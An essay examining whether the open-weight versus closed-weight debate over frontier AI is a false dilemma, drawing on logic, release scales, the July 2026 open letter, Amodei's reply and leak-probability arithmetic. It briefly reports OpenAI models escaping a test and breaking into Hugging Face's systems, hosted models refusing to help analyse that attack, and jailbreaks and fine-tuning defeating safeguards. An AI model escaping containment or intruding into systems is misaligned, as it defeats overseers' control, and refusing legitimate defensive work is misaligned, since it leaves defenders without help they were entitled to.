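# Is the choice between open-weight and closed-weight frontier AI models a false dilemma?

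## What it means to release a model

Companies that build large AI models have to decide who may use them, and how. Some publish the finished model as files that anyone can download and run. Others keep the files on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet, or keep the model to themselves. People in AI policy have long disagreed about this decision, especially for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to study, adapt and use the models without depending on a handful of companies. Opponents fear that criminals or hostile states will remove the safeguards, and that nobody will then be able to stop them. Both sides often speak as though open and closed were the only choices. Whether they are depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model.

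### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by a very long calculation. The model's weights are numbers used in this calculation. Training on a great many examples sets their values, which determine how the model behaves, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. Running a model also requires its architecture (the plan of the calculation) and code to carry it out, but the weights are the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

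Most people use AI models without having access to the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which passes them to a model on the provider's computers and returns the output. Someone who has the weights can do four things that these users either cannot do or can do only within limits the provider sets.

Someone who has the weights can run the model on a private machine, with no connection to the developer. This matters to hospitals and banks that must keep their data on site, and to people with unreliable internet.

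Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can teach it a neglected language or a specialist task, and takes far less computing power and skill than building a model from scratch. It can also remove the model's safeguards. API access differs in degree here, since some providers sell fine-tuning as a service; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. But the customer must work within the provider's limits and doesn't get a copy of the retrained model.

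An API returns a model's outputs, but researchers who want to know how the model arrived at them usually have to inspect the calculation itself, which released weights allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that some interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, needs direct access to the weights. So does some alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended.

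Finally, the holder can keep the model permanently. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a model on local hardware stays the same version and does not depend on any outside party. An API customer lacks this assurance because the provider may alter or retire the model. The developer cannot recall a copy that someone else has stored.

Anyone who has the weights can do all of this only if they can afford to run the model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta published in 2024. Stored at one byte per weight, it needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at roughly $25,000 each come to $200,000, not including a server. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, and with room for the longest inputs it accepts, it needs twelve chips, which cost about $300,000. The largest models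 have grown since. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's latest open release as a "3T-class" model, or roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, those weights would fill close to forty H100s, which would cost nearly $1 million at the same price, although compression can reduce that.

Publishing weights gives everyone permission to run a model, but at least at the frontier, fewer people have the practical means to do so. Many will therefore rent machines from a cloud company, which makes them dependent on that company instead of the developer. NTIA observes that a model's size affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work, since large models tend to run in commercial data centres.

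### What a provider can do while it hosts

When a model stays on the provider's computers, every request passes through them, which gives the provider several controls. The provider can check inputs for signs of an attack and block harmful outputs before the user sees them. It can keep logs and look for patterns of abuse across many conversations. It can limit how many requests each customer makes and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. It can add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) to the model's output. When somebody finds a flaw, the provider can fix the model for every user at once or go back to the previous version.

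The developer loses each of these controls when someone downloads the model and runs their own copy. It does not see the requests, so it cannot filter or log them. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues found that many standard procedures for managing AI risk assume the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and they had to rework those procedures for open weights.

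Hosting a model gives its provider only partial control. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Providers also do not know what happens to an output after it leaves the API. Tse and colleagues, who consider hosted deployment the easier case to manage, grant that providers have only a narrow view of how people use their models downstream. Hosting does let a provider intervene repeatedly and after the fact, though the provider may do so badly or not at all.

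Whoever hosts a model has these powers, and the host need not be the developer. Any company can download published weights and offer the model through its own API, with strict filters, loose ones or none. Moonshot sells API access to models whose weights it gives away. It can filter what passes through that service and expel a customer, but the customer can then download the weights or go to another host. An API's controls therefore bind everyone only if there is no other way to get access to the model.

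### Open-weight, closed-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The public cannot download the weights of a closed-weight model, but may be able to use the model through an app or an API. A fully closed model is one that nobody outside the developer can use at all. People often use "closed" for both a popular chatbot and a model that has never left the laboratory, which causes confusion because a person can object strongly to the second but be content with the first.

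Newspapers and companies often call a model open-source when only its weights are public. In software, open-source means that people get the source code, the form in which programmers write and change a program, and the right to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition for software, applies these four freedoms to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. Because nobody writes a model's weights, OSI had to decide what corresponds to source code. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully or practically share, but they must still fully describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it.

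Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative (OSI) standard for open-source AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight. It counts a group of models made mainly for research as open-source, including EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that OSI asks for.

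Licence conditions can also keep an open-weight model from being open-source. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, have a permissive licence that lets people do nearly anything with them, but others come with restrictions. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Meta has required products built on Llama to be labelled as such. These conditions do not stop anyone from downloading the models, and Lambert remarks that much in these licences is untested in court. Training code and a description of the data help people understand a model or build a similar one, but the weights matter most in the dispute about frontier models because they are enough to run and alter an existing model.

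### Solaiman's scale of release

Because "open" and "closed" each cover many release methods, several researchers have replaced the pair with a scale. The best known is in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It arranges the methods developers used to release their systems between 2018 and 2022 in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
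|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; they may not know that the model exists | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Staged | Access that widens over a planned period | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
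| Fully open | The weights and all other parts | BLOOM, a language model from the volunteer project BigScience |

Solaiman argues that each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. She treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer may offer a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone, or only to people it has approved. If it gives the weights only to approved researchers, the model is still closed-weight, because the public cannot download it.

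Five of the six levels (fully closed, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open) describe what outsiders can do with a model on a given day. The other, staged release, describes a planned move from one level to another. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. On any day in that period, the public either could or could not download a particular size. Solaiman placed GPT-2 under staged release because she sorted systems by how their developers first released them, but she adds that it "may fall under 'Downloadable' today". Other models have also changed levels (OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted to API access after seven months), but staged release is the only level named for the change itself.

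Some later scales list only states of access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has seven levels. It separates downloads for approved people from downloads for everyone, but has no level for staged release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves staged release out of its list of sharing options. It lists staged release under mitigations instead, as a way to find faults before a model is widely available.

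The distinction is easy to miss when a model's status changes quickly. On 24 October 2026, Radar Digital's *Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with advances in AI and 3D* (2026) reported that the model was available through Moonshot's app and API, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that anyone could download them from Hugging Face. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed-weight for at least eleven days, though Moonshot had publicly promised to release the weights, and it has been open-weight since, so whether it counts as open or closed depends on the date.

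### The position in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed-weight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December 2026 and placed the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag for 2026 at about four months. Raschka compared only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

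## When "open or closed" is a false dilemma

People who use "open or closed" as a premise in arguing what a developer should do assume there are no other options. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "closed". Logicians have long distinguished pairs of statements that cover every possibility from pairs that only appear to.

### Contradictories and contraries

Two statements are contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) gives these definitions and traces the doctrine to Aristotle. *Contradiction* (2006), in the same encyclopedia, gives examples of each. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories because one of them is true whatever she is doing. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are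 contraries because he may be neither.

*More on Dichotomization* (Govier, 2009) points out that not every distinction is a dichotomy. It defines a true dichotomy as both exclusive (A and B cannot both hold) and exhaustive (at least one of them must), or in symbols, (A or B) and not (A and B). Contraries are exclusive but not exhaustive.

People who commit the false dilemma usually treat contraries as if they were contradictories. Their argument often has this form:

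1. Either A or B.
2. Not A.
3. Therefore, B.

Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. According to *The Black-or-White Fallacy*, a page from Fallacy Files, an online guide to bad arguments, the fault lies in the first premise. Suppose someone reasons that today is either hot or cold, that it is not hot, and that it is therefore cold. On a mild day the first premise is false. "Either it is hot or it is not hot" would be true in any weather, but the argument could then conclude only that it is not hot, which is already the second premise, and not that it is cold.

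Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the ‘False Dilemma Fallacy’ (FDF)*, discuss a textbook example, the claim that we must either legalise drugs or keep building new prisons and filling them with drug offenders. This leaves out options such as fines and community service, so rejecting more prisons doesn't commit us to legalisation.

Conces and Walters disagree with the textbooks about what is wrong with a false dilemma. An "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true, so a missing alternative doesn't make it false. "It is hot or cold" is true on a cold day, even though mild days exist. They prefer to add the missing alternative and examine the fuller argument, "A or B or C; not A; therefore B", which is invalid because C may be the true one. They are right about plain statements of fact. But someone who argues about what to do needs a stronger first premise, that A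 and B are the *only* options, and one other available option makes that premise false.

### Two readings of "closed"

Models can be classified by whether anyone can download the weights and whether anyone outside the developer can use the model. People who may download a model may also run it, so there are three possibilities: the weights are public, the weights are not public but outsiders can use the model, or only the developer can use it.

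| | Can anyone download the weights? | Can anybody outside the developer use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-weight, but in use outside the developer | No | Yes |
| Fully closed | No | No |

"Open-weight" and "closed-weight" are contradictories. "Closed-weight" means "not open-weight", so every model is one or the other, however it is released. "Open-weight" and "fully closed" are contraries, so a model can't be both but can be neither. Claude Fable 5.2 is neither, because the public can use it but cannot download it.

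An argument can slide from the contradictory pair to the contrary pair without anyone noticing:

1. Either a developer publishes a model's weights or it keeps the model closed.
2. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot use it, test it or build on it.
3. It would be wrong to shut outsiders out of such an important technology.
4. Therefore, the developer should publish the weights.

No single meaning of "closed" makes both premises true. If it means closed-weight, premise 1 is certain, but every API customer is a counterexample to premise 2. If it means fully closed, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 leaves out the API access those customers have. The argument persuades because readers accept each premise under the meaning that makes it plausible.

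A supporter of publication can repair the argument by changing premise 2 to say that outsiders cannot inspect a closed-weight model's calculation, or keep a copy of the model, unless the developer lets them. That is true, and the conclusion then depends on how much those restrictions matter. The repaired argument is more modest, and it has to be weighed against whatever an opponent fears from publication.

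Opponents of publication can make a similar mistake if they start from "either the developer publishes the weights or it keeps the model closed" and then treat a closed model as a controlled one. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, just as it doesn't mean that the model is unavailable. Users can still jailbreak a closed-weight model, and a thief can copy its weights.

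According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often hear a denial as a claim of the opposite. "I don't like prunes" leaves room for indifference, but listeners hear dislike, and "unhappy" usually describes a worse state than "not happy". In the same way, people tend to hear "not open" as "shut". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) summarises a magazine article on whether developers should release advanced models openly or keep them "behind closed doors". Two paragraphs later it explains that people can reach closed models through a website, an app or an API, but a reader who remembers only the opening phrase will picture something fully closed.

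The word "access" can mislead in the opposite direction. In July 2026, journalists, including Fortune's (2026), asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman about a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models, and he repeatedly answered that the company believes in access. A paid API and a free download both provide access, so his answer is compatible with either.

### Two opposite mistakes about the middle

Someone who has found a middle ground between "open-weight" and "fully closed" may start to see one everywhere. Palomar College's *Middle Ground Fallacies*, a teaching page on logic, says that most such fallacies come from overlooking a middle ground, but a few come from looking for one where none exists.

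One such mistake, called denying the correlative, is to offer a third answer to a question that has only two. A judge asks a defendant, "Did you kill your landlord or not?", and the defendant replies, "I fought with him." The reply may be true and even important, but it doesn't answer the question. A company makes the same mistake if someone asks whether the public can download its model and, instead of saying no, it describes a generous programme for researchers.

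Whether the company is dodging the question depends on what the questioner wants to know. If someone asks "Is it open or closed?" to find out whether outsiders can use the model, the research programme is a good answer. It helps to find out which two options the questioner had in mind before accusing the company of evasion.

People make a different error, the argument to moderation, when they assume that a position must be right because it lies between two others. If one engineer thinks a bridge can carry ten tonnes and another thinks two, that is no reason to think it can carry six. A compromise on releasing models could combine the drawbacks of openness and secrecy if a developer published enough to help an attacker but too little to help a researcher. People who propose a middle course have to show that it has merits of its own.

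### Four tests for a third option

API access is enough to refute "open-weight or fully closed", but so are many arrangements that nobody would want. For example, a developer could auction one evening's use of its model and then lock it away. During that evening, the model would be neither open-weight nor fully closed. A genuine third option has to pass four tests. Only one of these is a matter of logic, and the other three are needed because the argument is meant to help people decide what to do.

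The logical test is whether the third option differs from both alternatives by definition, not just in name. The result depends on which alternatives are under discussion. API access is a third option when the choice is "open-weight or fully closed", but when the choice is "open-weight or closed-weight", it is a form of closed-weight access.

The third option must also be available. In a passage from *The Will to Believe* reproduced by Lander University, the philosopher William James observed that "Choose between going out with your umbrella or without it" does not force a choice, because one can stay at home. That reply works only if staying at home is possible. Many people on both sides of the dispute about models would welcome weights that anyone can download but nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. Researchers are trying to build such models, but Newsroom America mentions a recent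 preprint that found no current method can withstand every tampering attack. A fully tamper-proof open model is therefore not an available option for now, though it could become one if the technology improves.

An option must be relevant to what the parties want. James called a choice live if each alternative has some appeal for the person choosing. His example, "Be an agnostic or be a Christian", appears in Oklahoma State University's open textbook *Unit 2*. Supporters of publishing a model's weights want to run the model privately, retrain it, inspect it and keep it. Opponents want someone to be able to filter requests, notice abuse and withdraw access. No arrangement will give everyone all of this, but a useful one should give each side something it would lose if the other side won. A long technical paper about a model is easy to publish and is neither open nor closed weights, but it doesn't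 help a hospital that needs to run the model offline.

Whether an option is relevant depends on the party, because the people on each side want different things. A cheap API may satisfy a start-up that only needs good answers, but it offers almost nothing to a researcher who wants to examine the model's inner workings.

Finally, the option must last if it is to help a government planning for several years, even though an alternative that exists for only a week is enough to make "these are the only two options" false for that week. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, compares two models from that year. Anthropic had flagged its closed-weight Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download,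 outscored it on general benchmarks. The report cautions that those benchmarks did not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But if a rival publishes the weights of a model with the same ability that a developer is holding back, the developer's restrictions no longer keep that ability from anyone.

How far open-weight models should lag behind closed-weight ones depends on what people do with the time. A few months may be enough for software companies to repair flaws that a new model is good at finding, but would not be enough to build a new vaccine factory. The present lag of three to four months could therefore be useful against cyberattacks but nearly useless against a pandemic.

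### Four scopes of the choice

People who disagree about "open or closed" are sometimes talking about choices of different scope. The narrowest is whether the public can download a particular model's weights at a particular time, which is a yes-or-no choice.

A model can be closed at first and open later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction only rules out having and lacking the same property *at the same time and in the same respect*, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's move from closed-weight to open-weight doesn't violate it. "Open from the first day" and "never open" are contraries, which means both can be false, as they are when a developer releases the weights at a later date. A developer can't move a model from open to closed, however, because nobody can recall published weights.

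A developer can also publish the weights of one model and sell access to another. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that Google and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open weights although both offer mostly closed models. This is consistent, because a company can keep most of its models closed and still value the freedom to release others.

The widest choice concerns the whole market, where the traditional square of opposition fits well. "Every frontier model is open-weight" and "No frontier model is open-weight" are contraries, and both are false if some developers publish their weights and others don't. "Some frontier models are open-weight" and "Some frontier models are not" can both be true, and logicians call them subcontraries.

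Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has publicly supported having both open and closed models. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post, on 24 July 2026, included the sentence "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". In March he had gone further, telling a conference panel that "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) gives his commercial reasoning. He expects open models to introduce more people to AI, many of whom will still go on to pay for closed services that are more convenient, reliable and powerful.

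This is a coherent description of a possible market, and it answers the view that one kind of model must drive out the other. But it only settles whether the market as a whole has to choose between them. A developer who has just trained a model still has to decide whether to release its weights now, and "both" doesn't help with that decision.

Answering "both" is also not a neutral position between the two camps. Suppose that models above a certain level could help an attacker do serious harm. People who fear this want no model of that kind to be open-weight, so even one would defeat their demand. If frontier models have reached that level, Huang is asking for what these people oppose. Having closed models as well doesn't address their fear, because an attacker will use the open one. A mixed market thus gives supporters of publication most of what they want and these opponents very little.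 Huang may be right that the benefits are worth it, but showing this takes an argument about risks and benefits, which calling for both kinds of model doesn't provide.

### The letter of July 2026

Huang's post drew attention to an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Moonshot had published its model Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and officials in Washington were discussing what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House had considered imposing conditions on US companies that used Chinese models, such as requiring them to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. The letter began with about 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August and interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent the government from banning or limiting open-weight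 models.

One could read a false dilemma into the letter. The signatories write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", and shortly afterwards that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe". Read as a disjunctive syllogism, the argument would be that the United States must either leave open weights alone or rely solely on closed models, that relying solely on closed models is unwise, and that it should therefore leave open weights alone. The first premise is false, because Congress could, for instance, allow most models to be open-weight and require safety tests for the most capable.

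The signatories never state that premise, and some of their wording counts against it. They object to "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restrictions that are not premature, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also don't confuse closed-weight models with fully closed ones. Two of the advantages they claim for open weights would make no sense if closed models had no customers: organisations can avoid "paying frontier-model prices for every task", and customers can avoid being tied to one provider.

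A better reading is that Microsoft and the other signatories seize the open-weight horn of the dilemma. Palomar College's *False Dilemma* explains that one can answer a dilemma by going between the horns, which means finding another option, or by seizing a horn, which means arguing that it isn't as bad as it looks. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need capable models too and that many independent reviewers will find more faults.

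One of the letter's two weak points is the signatories' claim that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is true of a fully closed model, but it needs qualification for the models that companies actually sell. Outsiders can find many failures of a model with an API by using it, though they cannot look inside. Here the letter comes closest to confusing the two readings of "closed".

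The letter's other weak point is that it doesn't mention giving approved defenders special access to a hosted model, or releasing weights in stages. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need it too, but that doesn't mean everyone must be able to download it. LibreTexts' *False Dilemma Fallacy* defines the fallacy broadly, as unfairly presenting too few choices, so a critic has some grounds for complaint. I hesitate to call the omission unfair, because people writing to oppose a ban are not obliged to list every lesser measure.

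Hugging Face, one of the signatories, also had a recent reason to doubt that hosted models would serve defenders. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help on security grounds, Axios reports, so it used open models that it could run itself. Ordinary hosted access failed a defender in this case, though a provider might be able to make better arrangements.

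### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Some people had accused the company of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business. Three days after the letter's date, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

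The ban that officials were reportedly considering would have stopped US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei considers this pointless as a defence against misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out cyberattacks or biological attacks. The weights would also have stayed online for everyone else, so even the measure that alarmed the signatories would not have made any model closed-weight.

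Amodei wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from testing. The testing rule is a third option for the whole market, besides "publish everything" and "publish nothing", so Amodei does not assert the false premise that those are the only two.

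The rule could still end in a plain yes or no for a single model. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, but a test with no consequences would do little, so presumably the developer would have to make the model safer or withhold it. If no open-weight model above some level of capability could pass, the rule would effectively ban open weights above that level. Critics may suspect that this is the aim, although Amodei leaves the result of the tests open and mentions research that might make open-weight models safer.

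The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputes the idea that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. They were less cautious in their claims about defence, where the two sides do disagree. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, waiting a few months before making such a model public would achieve little.

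They also disagree about who must produce evidence, and when. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, whereas Amodei wants developers to test for danger before anyone can be harmed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay defending open models, takes a position close to the letter's. It recommends permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. All of these rules are conditional, and none of their proponents believes that a country must choose between publishing every model and hiding every model.

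### Two reports that reject the binary

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the idea of models as either open-source or closed-source "presents a false dichotomy". They point to Solaiman's scale of release for the options in between.

Whether they are right depends, again, on which two categories are being compared. They use "open-source" loosely, for models whose architecture and weights are publicly available, and every model either meets that definition or doesn't. Their remark is correct if "closed-source" means completely private, as DeepMind's Chinchilla was. They contrast Chinchilla with GPT-4 and Claude 2, which outsiders could use through an API even though the weights weren't public.

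Their own advice still relies on a binary choice between releasing the weights to the public and withholding them. They advise developers and governments to accept that certain very capable models will be too dangerous for open release, "at least initially". For those models they suggest alternatives such as special access for researchers and auditors, or a gradual release. Special access doesn't give the public the weights, and a gradual release does so only at its last step. The phrase "false dichotomy" can therefore encourage someone who only wants to use or test a model, but someone who wants the weights would still be refused or have to wait.

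In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues object to treating openness as a goal in itself and to letting ideology, precedent or commercial pressure decide how open a model should be. They propose making models open in proportion to their demonstrated safety. They call this a tiered approach, but their tiers sort models based on risk, whereas tiered access to a hosted model gives different users different levels of access. Most models could stay open under their scheme, while the riskiest would go only to approved researchers or stay in controlled environments.

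As a policy for the whole market, this is a real alternative to publishing everything or nothing. The choice remains for each model, because somebody still has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough to let the public download it. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually become too capable to be safe at any tier of openness, leaving most of the world without access to them, and they accept that this may be the safest course. For those models, their scheme would have the same result as a ban on publication.

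## Where the choice really has two sides

Someone who opposes publishing weights can accept that API access shows there are more options than open-weight and fully closed, and still argue that one part of the decision has only two sides. On this view, publishing the weights is the only form of release a developer can never take back, so whether to publish is a different kind of decision from what to charge, whom to serve or when to launch.

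### The argument from irreversibility

The full argument has four premises, one of which follows from the two before it:

1. Anyone who downloads published weights can make perfect copies and pass them on.
2. The developer cannot collect those copies, watch how people use them or make anyone install a corrected version.
3. A developer that has published its weights therefore cannot return to its earlier position.
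4. Under every other arrangement, the developer can still change its mind.
5. Therefore every way of releasing a model falls on one of two sides: it either ends the developer's control for good or leaves it in place.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Weights are files, and their size only makes them slower to transfer. Sending three trillion weights at one byte each over a 100-megabit connection would take a little under three days, a small obstacle compared with the cost of training such a model.

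Premise 2 is a practical claim, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a developer regrets a release after 1,000 people have downloaded the weights, and each of them is 99% likely to delete the files on request. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. The people most likely to misuse the model are also the least likely to cooperate. As Seger and colleagues point out, someone who wants to exploit a flaw in a model has every reason to refuse the update that fixes it.

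A licence restores little of the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Publication also makes the developer's own safety tests less informative. Seger and colleagues warn that a model that behaved safely in tests may not stay safe once other people can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it.

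Premise 3 is true of the files, but it doesn't rule out preventing the harm. AI Frontiers concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but points out that others can still intervene. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair vulnerable software, and firms that make synthetic DNA can refuse an order. If these defences are strong enough to stop the worst things people could do with a particular model, its developer can accept that releasing it is irreversible.

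Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason to wait when waiting is likely to teach us something. Irreversibility isn't an objection in itself, since a scientist can't take back a published paper either, and we rarely think that a reason not to publish. Seger and colleagues expect that some models that are too risky to publish now will become safe to publish as society prepares for them. A developer that waits can still use what it learns to decide whether to publish. The drawback of waiting, according to AI Frontiers, is that everyone who needs a capable model depends on a few large companies in the meantime.

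Premise 4 is the weakest. It holds for a hosted model, since the provider can close accounts or shut the service down. It fails for gated weights, which the developer hands over to approved recipients. They can copy the files, run them without being monitored and ignore updates, just as the public can with an open-weight model. The developer has a list of the recipients and a contract with each, but no longer has sole possession of the weights.

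The argument therefore conflates two boundaries. A developer can no longer monitor or correct a model once the weights leave its own computers, and it also loses any say over who has them once they become public. Gated weights have crossed the first boundary but not the second, and how long that lasts depends on the recipients.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose a developer gives its weights to *n* approved recipients, and each has a probability *p* of leaking them to the public. The chance that one particular recipient keeps them private is 1 − *p*. If the recipients act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

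1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for a frontier model.

| Approved recipients | If each leaks with probability 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. When each recipient's chance is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of recipients. A developer that wants ten times as many recipients at the same overall risk therefore has to cut each one's chance of leaking to a tenth.

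These figures may overstate the risk because they assume that leaks are independent. If recipients all stored the weights with the same software, a single flaw could cause many leaks at once. For a given *p*, this clustering lowers the chance of any leak happening. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, 5,000 recipients are no riskier than one. For a small group, independence is close to the worst case. If leaks never coincided, the chance for 100 recipients would be 10%, compared with 9.5% under independence (rounded to 10% in the table).

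Other simplifications make the figures too optimistic. A developer that approves 5,000 applicants will probably check each one less carefully than one that approves five, so *p* is likely to rise with *n*. The formula also leaves out time. If each recipient's risk is 0.1% per year, 100 recipients have a 39% chance of at least one leak within five years. A recipient may also be a laboratory where thirty people know the password, which would raise *p*.

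The formula also counts only public leaks. A recipient could instead sell a copy to a single criminal group, and the developer might never find out. The model would still be closed-weight, but the people whom opponents of publication fear most would have it.

### Weights that leaked

The best-known leak of gated weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which meant that people who downloaded them also shared them with others. Meta sent takedown notices for some copies but couldn't get the weights back.

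In January 2024 the French company Mistral had a similar experience with a model that became known as Miqu. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy carried a watermark. Watermarks can help a developer identify who broke the agreement, which may deter others, but they can't undo a leak.

In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked before the company had published them. Solaiman reports that the leak came 12 days after Stability AI released a hosted version. The company had always meant to publish the weights, so the leak only made them available earlier. It would have been much more serious if the company had been using the time before publication to decide whether publishing them was safe.

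These cases show that gating can fail quickly, but not how often it fails, because the news covers leaks and not the laboratories that keep their weights private for another year. Solaiman seems right that gating downloads is an unreliable technical barrier, since researchers share things with colleagues and the developer can't watch them all, but that it still makes the weights harder to get.

More recently, some developers have arranged to run frontier models on other organizations' premises, with far fewer recipients. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and has experience protecting secrets. Later that year Google began offering its Gemini models on servers in customers' buildings, including sites with no internet connection.

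Neither arrangement appears to have led to a public leak. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a small group of sites would probably have no leaks even if each were fairly careless. For example, if each of twenty sites had a 14% chance of leaking a model, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did.

Google's arrangement could also let a customer run a model privately without the usual need to possess a copy of it. The servers use encrypted hardware designed to stop the customer from extracting the weights, though this depends on the hardware withstanding attack. A hospital could keep its patients' data on site, but a researcher couldn't study the model's inner workings. Opponents of publication would get some protection against copying, but the developer can't see what anyone asks the model to do on a disconnected machine.

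### Verified downloads and the UK Biobank breach

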